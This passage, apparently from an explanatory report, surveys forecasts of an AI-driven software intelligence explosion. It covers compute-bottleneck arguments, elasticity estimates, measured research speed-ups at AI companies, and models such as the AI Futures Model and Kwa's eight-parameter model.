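| All ten together | 345 days | 114 days | 75 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Even with r at 0.5, they take less than a year, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. With a low r, progress slows over time, but a large initial speed-up can still bring several years of progress before it does.

In the full model, r falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. With every parameter at its median, the limit is 44 doublings away and r drops below 1 after eight doublings. The company completes about 26 doublings in the first year, as many as it would have completed in 6.5 years at the old pace. Because Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, they would count this as a little over three years of overall progress.

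When the model was run many times with different values, at least three years of overall AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years did in about 20%. For progress within four months, the figures were about 40% and 10%.

Davidson and Houlden don't expect a pace 30 times the recent one over a full year unless someone discovers a radically different kind of AI. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so 30 years of progress in one year would take 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, about twice their upper estimate of what is possible. Even ten years of progress in one would require the limits on software to be far off and r to stay high until software gets close to them. Training time could also slow progress, since a new model takes about three months to train. But when they assumed that the company would use some of its efficiency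 gains to shorten training runs, the results hardly changed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day.

Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation without an initial speed-up and found that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the last. The result depends heavily on λ, the parameter for duplicated work in the ideas-production equation, which they set to 1.4. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make discovery 2.6 times faster, which implies that researchers never get in each other's way. If λ is instead 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's value for the effect of parallel labour, and r stays the same, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last and the tenfold acceleration takes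 about six years.

### The objection that experiments need compute

Even a brilliant AI researcher often can't predict which training method will work best in a large model, so researchers have to run experiments to find out. Millions of automated researchers could choose experiments better, stop the hopeless ones early and fix every bug. But once they had removed the waste, the pace of progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement would take more experiments than the last. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would therefore slow, no matter how intelligent the researchers were.

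This argument doesn't require any doubt about what AI systems will be able to do. It would apply even to a perfect automated researcher.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer minimizing costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

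The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

research pace = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed. If ρ is −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7, the labour term becomes 100 to the power −0.4, or 0.158. The compute term stays at 1, so the average of the two is 0.579. Raising that to the power 1/−0.4 gives 3.9, so a hundred times as much labour makes research less than four times as fast. With infinite labour, the labour term falls to zero and research speed reaches its limit of 0.5 to the power −2.5, or about 5.7 times the starting speed.

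| σ | ρ | Research pace with 100 times the labour | Maximum pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 | None |

Researchers at Epoch AI used the elasticity in the second row to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They took it from a study of American manufacturing, which found 0.7 between labour and capital, and concluded that the loop would slow to a stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes a σ of 1, as in the fourth row, so it has no such limit.

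### Davidson's replies

Davidson answered this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), starting with the evidence from other industries. Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise to make better use of whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

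These are good reasons to distrust the 0.7, but they don't show that the true figure for AI research is higher. A laboratory full of AI systems may reorganise its work quickly but still have to wait for experiments.

Another reply is that as algorithms improve, a fixed stock of chips can run more of the experiments researchers need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes the same point about training runs. Sceptics answer that efficiency gains only allow more experiments at levels of ability that models have already reached. They argue that improving the best model requires experiments that each use a sizable fraction of the compute in the largest training run, and that better algorithms don't change how many of those the chips can run.

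Davidson's objection to Josephson also applies here. Algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen for a decade. This is strong evidence against the extreme view that labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the fall in experiments.

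Davidson also thinks the maximum speed-ups in the CES table are too low. A company with unlimited superhuman researchers could improve every part of its software, learn from smaller experiments and invent better ones, so a maximum below ten times seems implausible. Davidson concedes that sceptics can accept a low maximum. Nobody has observed such a company, so this part of the dispute rests on intuition.

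The most important reply, if true, is that AI can improve in several ways and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Researchers might get a long way with better data, or with better software around existing models, neither of which needs many large training runs. The CES formula assumes that the scarcest input limits research, but developers can switch to whichever method uses the least compute. No one knows how far those methods alone would go.

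Davidson estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Davidson thinks the choice of ρ within that range matters little early on. This seems to understate the difference, because with a thousandfold increase in labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson agreed, but thought the point was weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

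### What company data show

The first attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies gave two opposite answers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute.

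The estimate of σ using raw compute was 2.58. As chips became cheaper relative to researchers, companies increased compute per employee more than proportionally, which is what we would expect if compute and researchers could easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as raw compute became cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

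Whether an explosion is possible depends largely on which of these versions is used. If σ is above 1, the software loop accelerates as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could also have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. They therefore assumed a constant number of near-frontier experiments, then estimated how companies responded to changes in the price of those experiments. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute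 for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The high estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1. Crossing that threshold may matter less in practice than it seems. With a σ of 0.89 and equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would still speed up research about sevenfold, and the limit on the speedup from adding labour would be above 300-fold. A bottleneck that weak would barely affect the first years of takeoff.

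### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

The evidence on r has similar problems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research input. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues, but two of the three 90% intervals include values well below 1. Counting papers leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, as well as compute, which grew alongside the number of researchers and accounts for part of the progress.

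Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, based on its share of OpenAI's research spending. If only labour grows, their estimates of r must be cut to a third, which puts all of them below 1. Chan and colleagues leave compute out for simplicity, so their tenfold acceleration is based on the full values.

Davidson and Houlden adjusted for fixed compute by reducing r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If they had cut it by two-thirds and left their other adjustments unchanged, their median would be about 0.5. This one adjustment accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about an intelligence explosion.

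Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team discovers. They also propose testing how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and how much progress comes from better data. These experiments would separate the effects of causes that have always changed together, though some would require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

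*An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, gives a more pessimistic view of what experiments can settle soon. It argues that today's AI systems can't yet do the whole job of a researcher, so an experiment would find diminishing returns to their work even if a later system could keep the feedback loop going. This is a fair criticism of experiments that use AI agents as the labour, but it applies less to experiments on human teams, which could still show how much researchers need compute.

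Tasks that only people can do might also hold the loop back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as many tasks that all have to get done. Better technology lowers the cost of automated work and shrinks the share of tasks reserved for people. Making existing automated researchers cheaper helps less and less if people still have to do some of the work. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it can't show how those limits interact with the human bottleneck.

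### How much AI speeds up researchers now

AI agents already do a large part of the work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human labour in mid-August 2026. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

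These figures measure activity, and it is hard to tell how much faster research became. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's compute also grew, which could explain some of the extra experiments. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do, because the hardest tasks to automate take up more of researchers' time, and compute may become more of a bottleneck.

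Direct estimates of the speed-up mostly come from asking people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR first released as a note in July, collected several:

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-reported, and not limited to AI researchers |
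| Anthropic staff using Claude, April 2026 | About 4 times | Self-reported, and probably too high |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | More code isn't the same as more progress |

People can misjudge their own productivity, and even accurate answers would cover only the labour part of research. If labour has a third of the weight, a fourfold gain in its productivity speeds up research only 1.6-fold. Labour productivity would then need to have risen eightfold for AI labour to have already doubled the speed of progress, as Davidson estimates.

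These estimates help to show whether AI could cancel a compute slowdown. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive in the 14 months after coding agents appeared in February 2025, their productivity grew about 3.3-fold a year. With staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year, the figure used earlier, effective research labour would grow about fivefold a year, close to the 6.7-fold growth needed to cancel a halving of compute growth. With the top figure from METR's survey instead, effective labour would grow just under threefold a year.

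But the 6.7-fold figure assumes that labour has two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending reverses these weights. With their weights, labour would have to grow nearly 60-fold a year, and even the highest survey answer is far below that. Today's AI systems can soften a serious compute slowdown, but forecasters shouldn't assume they can cancel one.

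METR also tested how much AI agents can discover by themselves, giving them increasing budgets to speed up the NanoGPT training task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement and could keep finding more. The agents' results come from a single run on a problem people had already worked on for two years, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general. They do suggest that running more copies of a current agent is a poor substitute for running a better agent.

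### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute over how labour and compute combine by measuring the whole loop. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate with human labour, chips and other outside inputs held fixed. In their model, that happens when the following product is greater than 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of algorithmic progress

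The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's general ability. One unit of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by e (about 2.7) and raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

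The estimate of the actual speed-up per point uses the fourfold speed-up reported at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself yet.

That conclusion depends on rough inputs. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But the 9% estimate assumes that a gain in researchers' productivity produces an equal gain in research effort. If labour has only a third of the weight, the estimate falls to about 3%. The true speed-up is also probably less than fourfold.

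Early coding agents may not have helped at all, so most of the gain probably came from the latest models, and the average probably understates their effect. If all of the gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 17%, above even the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents, because outsiders need those figures to calculate the threshold properly.

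Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration either. AI may be good at improving some parts of the software, such as the code that makes chips run efficiently, and much worse at improving others. If chips already run at half their maximum efficiency, perfect code can only double their output. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow to the pace of the parts that AI is worse at improving.

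### Feedback through chips

AI systems could eventually help remove the compute bottleneck. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more of them.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude |
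|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The hardware loops are slower but more likely to accelerate. Past data suggest that doubling all research inputs into chips led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many new ones, and any improvement in their design would push the returns above 1. With all three loops running, Forethought estimates a 90% chance of eventual acceleration, if regulation and conflict don't interfere.

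A company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop. This loop is already running, but companies still have to wait for new factories and power stations to be built. If scarce chips caused a slowdown, better software could help within months, while better chip designs would take a year or more to reach data centers in large numbers. AI-driven chip production could do little about a shortage at the end of the decade unless it first shortened the lead time for new factories.

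## How to run a complete forecast with fast and slow settings

Compute, algorithms and automation affect one another. If chip supply slows, better AI systems arrive later, so AI does less research in the meantime and algorithms improve more slowly too. Forecasters therefore use simulations that recalculate all three together as time passes. Because many inputs are guesses, they run a simulation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges, then report the median date and the spread.

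### Davidson's compute-centric model

Today's simulations build on the one Davidson published in 2023 with the *Takeoff speeds report*. Davidson's simulation starts from an estimate, based on the human brain, of how much training compute AGI would need. It divides the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Automation speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient and raises effective compute again. Slower growth in compute leaves developers with smaller training runs and fewer experiments, which weakens this cycle.

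Davidson's settings put AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the same model with updated inputs gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. In December 2025 the group replaced the models behind that scenario with the AI Futures Model. It keeps Davidson's cycle but estimates how much effective compute each milestone needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons rather than by comparing AI with the brain.

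**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for coding. A simple forecast would extend the time-horizon trend until the horizon seems long enough for that job. The model slows the trend because compute and staff won't keep growing at recent rates, and speeds it up because AI helps with research. It also usually assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, because if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point.

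**Automating research judgement.** After coding is automated, people still choose research directions, select experiments and interpret the results. In the model, this skill is called "research taste". The second stage ends when AI matches the research taste of the best human, a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when coding is automated or if its taste improves quickly, and longer if compute for experiments is scarce.

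**The acceleration afterwards.** In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The pace depends heavily on whether better taste alone can keep progress accelerating, without more compute or better coding. At Lifland's median settings it can't, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the fifth would take about six. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and some of those runs go from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In other simulations the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers get more compute. A chip shortage should therefore lengthen slow takeoffs much more than fast ones.

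### Where a slowdown enters the model

The forecasters estimate the leading developer's compute and the number of its human researchers outside the equations, then feed both in as curves that flatten over time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, approximates the compute curve. In it, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, and then the yearly factor falls steadily to 1.25 by 2058. Measured in doublings per year, growth drops to 73% of its earlier pace in 2030 and to 23% by 2058.

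The AI Futures Model already includes a gradual compute slowdown, so anyone who adds a delay for scarce chips to its dates may be counting the same slowdown twice.

The flattening curves also help explain why the forecasts have long tails. The AI Futures Project told a reader that compute and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, which spreads the later outcomes over more years. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

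Several other settings slow the model down. Experimental compute can be a tighter bottleneck, ideas can get harder to find more quickly, or AI can need a longer time horizon before it replaces programmers. The shape of the time-horizon trend matters even more, as these runs show:

| Settings | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, with each doubling easier than the last | 2029 |
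| The same, with a steady doubling time of about four months | 2030 |
| The same, with a steady doubling time at the slower rate Kokotajlo had assumed | 2034 |
| Kwa's test, changing only how the difficulty of each doubling grows | 2028 to 2049 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the model's dates using their own judgement. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2029 to 2030, and Lifland moved his from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. Lifland also adjusted towards a faster takeoff, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which Lifland thought could matter within that time.

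### Why the new model gave later dates than AI 2027

The older model forecast a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median settings, it gave January 2027 if the doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gave December 2031. The often-quoted delay of three to five years comes from comparing these dates, but five years is the fairer figure because the new model also assumes easier doublings.

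| Change, using Lifland's settings | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research needs experimental compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates of other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Two of the five years come from compute and staffing limits that the older model had ignored or underestimated.

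The largest change corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The older model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast, but in the ideas-production equation the boost is temporary. The older model also overestimated how much early AI systems would help, partly because of a bug in how it interpolated between the present and the superhuman coder.

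Only 0.6 years of the delay came from evidence that time horizons had grown more slowly than expected. The rest came from changes to the model and other inputs, so a forecast can move by years even when little has happened in AI.

### The updates of 2026

The forecasts then moved back towards the earlier dates.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
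| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row uses the starting points in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which are slightly earlier than the adjusted dates from December.

The April change came mostly from coding progress. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. New METR data supported the faster doubling time, but the lower requirement was a judgement based on how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed.

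In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate how close AI is to that milestone: the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster programmers work with AI).

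They also offered a version simple enough to calculate by hand. It assumes that the speed-up AI adds, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

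Changing one number at a time shows which matter:

| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Uplift is now only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |

The answer changes much less than in the time-horizon runs. But the simple version has no compute input, so it can't show the effect of a slowdown. Forecasters have to use the full model for that, because its uplift and revenue depend on AI capabilities, and therefore on effective compute.

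Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but the three methods aren't fully independent. The same people chose the parameters, and all three methods use the same projections of compute and staff, so their agreement isn't evidence that those projections are right. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with a median of January 2029, added that nobody had updated the projections since December and that AI investment now looked likely to be higher.

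The August version also added a simulation of the leading model's training run, because software improvements don't help until a developer has trained a model that uses them. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assumed AI would develop as fast as technically possible. Some of them had assumed this all along, but their documentation had implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

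### The November surprise

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. If labour has a third of the weight in research, staff would have to become almost five times as productive to achieve that speed-up.

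Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group kept the model but discarded every run that didn't match the new estimate. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth since May, though rapid, was less than the model usually produced on its way to 1.7-fold.

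Simpler extrapolations gave later dates. Extrapolating from recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and using researchers' own estimates of their productivity gave mid-2028. The group based its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on these results and other evidence. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

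There are two reasons to be cautious about the February date. First, filtering can select the runs that fit a surprise, but it can't fix a model with the wrong structure, and the group reached no firm conclusion about why its model had failed. Second, the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

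In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in experimental compute probably drove part of the acceleration. If so, the filtered runs overstate AI's contribution, and a chip shortage would remove some of the recent gains. Tadepalli also points out that faster AI research doesn't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that excels at everything else. That step may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect.

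### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa built a model with eight to find out how much of the detail matters. It combines two equations:

dS/dt ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × S))^v)

The first is the ideas-production equation with some additions. S is algorithmic efficiency (A in the earlier equations), L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half of all research tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each of the rest. At 99% automation, they can put in a hundred times as much. But α is about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so this hundredfold gain speeds up research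 only 2.6-fold.

The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly it takes over the others. Automation follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25–50% |
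| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5–4.2 |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3–1 |
| Labour's share of the research exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 12–35% |
| Sum of the research exponents, α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, as described above |

Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times more effective compute at the low end of the range for 1/v and about 240 million times more at the high end. If effective compute kept growing at its initial rate of 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end.

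The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 (METR gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher in most simulations. Kwa chose several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates everything and that its time horizon doesn't grow faster than exponentially. The model also leaves out superhuman research taste, so it is of little use for forecasting takeoff after researchers are automated.

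In this model too, a compute slowdown means fewer experiments, smaller training runs and less automation. With every range set to its midpoint, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. The table shows what happens if, from the start of 2028, compute doubles half as often as Kwa assumes.

| Milestone | Kwa's compute path | Compute growth halves from 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks automated | Early 2029 | Late 2029 | About 7 months |
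| 99% of tasks automated | Early 2033 | Early 2037 | About 4 years |

The four-year delay is close to what Whitfill and colleagues' model with researchers would give for a milestone due five years after the slowdown begins. Automation doesn't make up for the slowdown, because labour has a small weight and the slowdown also delays automation itself.

Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it "hits a wall". Kwa uses "wall" to mean something like slower growth in both compute and staff, combined with no new architectures and no useful new ways to spend resources. At the midpoint settings, however, halving compute growth alone delays 99% automation past 2036.

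### What critics changed and what they didn't

The most detailed criticism of the older *AI 2027* model came from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger. In the version where doublings got easier, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, so an infinite number of doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at a minute or a day. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the assumed curve and only slightly on how capable AI is today.

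In response to titotal, the forecasters agreed that a graph they had shared online didn't represent the model's typical results, and they dropped one of their arguments that doublings would get easier. They also agreed that their forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, didn't fit the time horizons used elsewhere in the model. They paid titotal $500 for finding the problems. But they kept the assumption that doublings would eventually get easier, and it carried over into the AI Futures Model.

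The next table reproduces the effect, starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours that METR measured in May 2026, with the first doubling taking four months. It shows how many years AI would need to reach three horizons that an Automated Coder might require. Kokotajlo had wondered whether a horizon of a month would be enough or a century would be necessary.

| Each doubling takes | One month | One year | 100 years |
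|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| The same time | 1.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% more time | 2.4 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

Choosing a time horizon of a century instead of a month changes the forecast by little more than a year with easier doublings, but by almost ten years with harder ones. This makes Kwa's swing from 2028 to 2049 less surprising. The uplift method added in August partly addresses the objection because it doesn't need a time horizon.

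Time horizons may also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, horizons at work would trail the extrapolated ones by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of real research work, but a smaller one for forecasts based on measured speed-ups.

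Whether 33 parameters are too many is harder to settle. More parameters let forecasters include more of what matters, but also give them more ways to reach the answer they expect. The AI Futures Project defends detailed models as a way to make its reasoning explicit, and lets people change the parameters on its website. Kwa found that the project's conclusions held up fairly well in a simpler model. But Kwa's ranges were educated guesses taken partly from other forecasting models, so some of the agreement may come from shared guesses. Kwa also doubts that anyone can usefully test the simpler model on earlier data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

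### Which inputs to change first

To judge an unfamiliar model, start with a run at its published settings and record the dates of one near milestone and one distant one. Then change these inputs one at a time:

1. **Compute growth.** Halve it from a particular year, after checking whether the model already includes a slowdown. If neither date moves, the model probably extrapolates from the calendar, like the simple uplift calculation, and can't answer questions about chip shortages.
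2. **The link between ability and automation.** Depending on the model, this could be the time horizon needed to replace a programmer, the difficulty of each further doubling, or Kwa's v. Try the lowest and highest values that you find believable.
3. **How quickly ideas get harder to find.** In Kwa's model, this and the speed of automation delay 99% automation the most. Raising β to 0.9 moves it only to 2034, however, and Kwa gets dates after 2036 only by combining a high β with slow automation. So test the two together as well.
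4. **The balance between labour and compute.** Test this with compute growing slowly. Kwa found that it had little effect at the default settings, but labour and compute both grow fast there, so either can drive progress. When compute becomes scarce, the choice should matter more.

A large swing means that the date depends mostly on the forecaster's choice for that input. This may be acceptable if good evidence supports the choice, as with near-term compute growth. But if the choice is a guess, as with the difficulty of future doublings, the median date deserves little weight, and separate fast and slow forecasts are more useful.

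A small swing can also mislead if the tested range is too narrow, and the speed-up of November 2026 nearly fell outside even Kokotajlo's.

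## How to account for slow adoption and limited investment

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler model take the growth of compute as given. But how much anyone will pay for that compute depends on how quickly customers adopt AI.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws then change to make the most of them. In a World Bank conference talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrated the first three stages with large language models, AI code editors and people who make simple apps with those editors.

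Invention and adoption each have their own speed limit, and slow adoption can also hold back invention. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, companies often can't improve a product much until they see how it fails in use.

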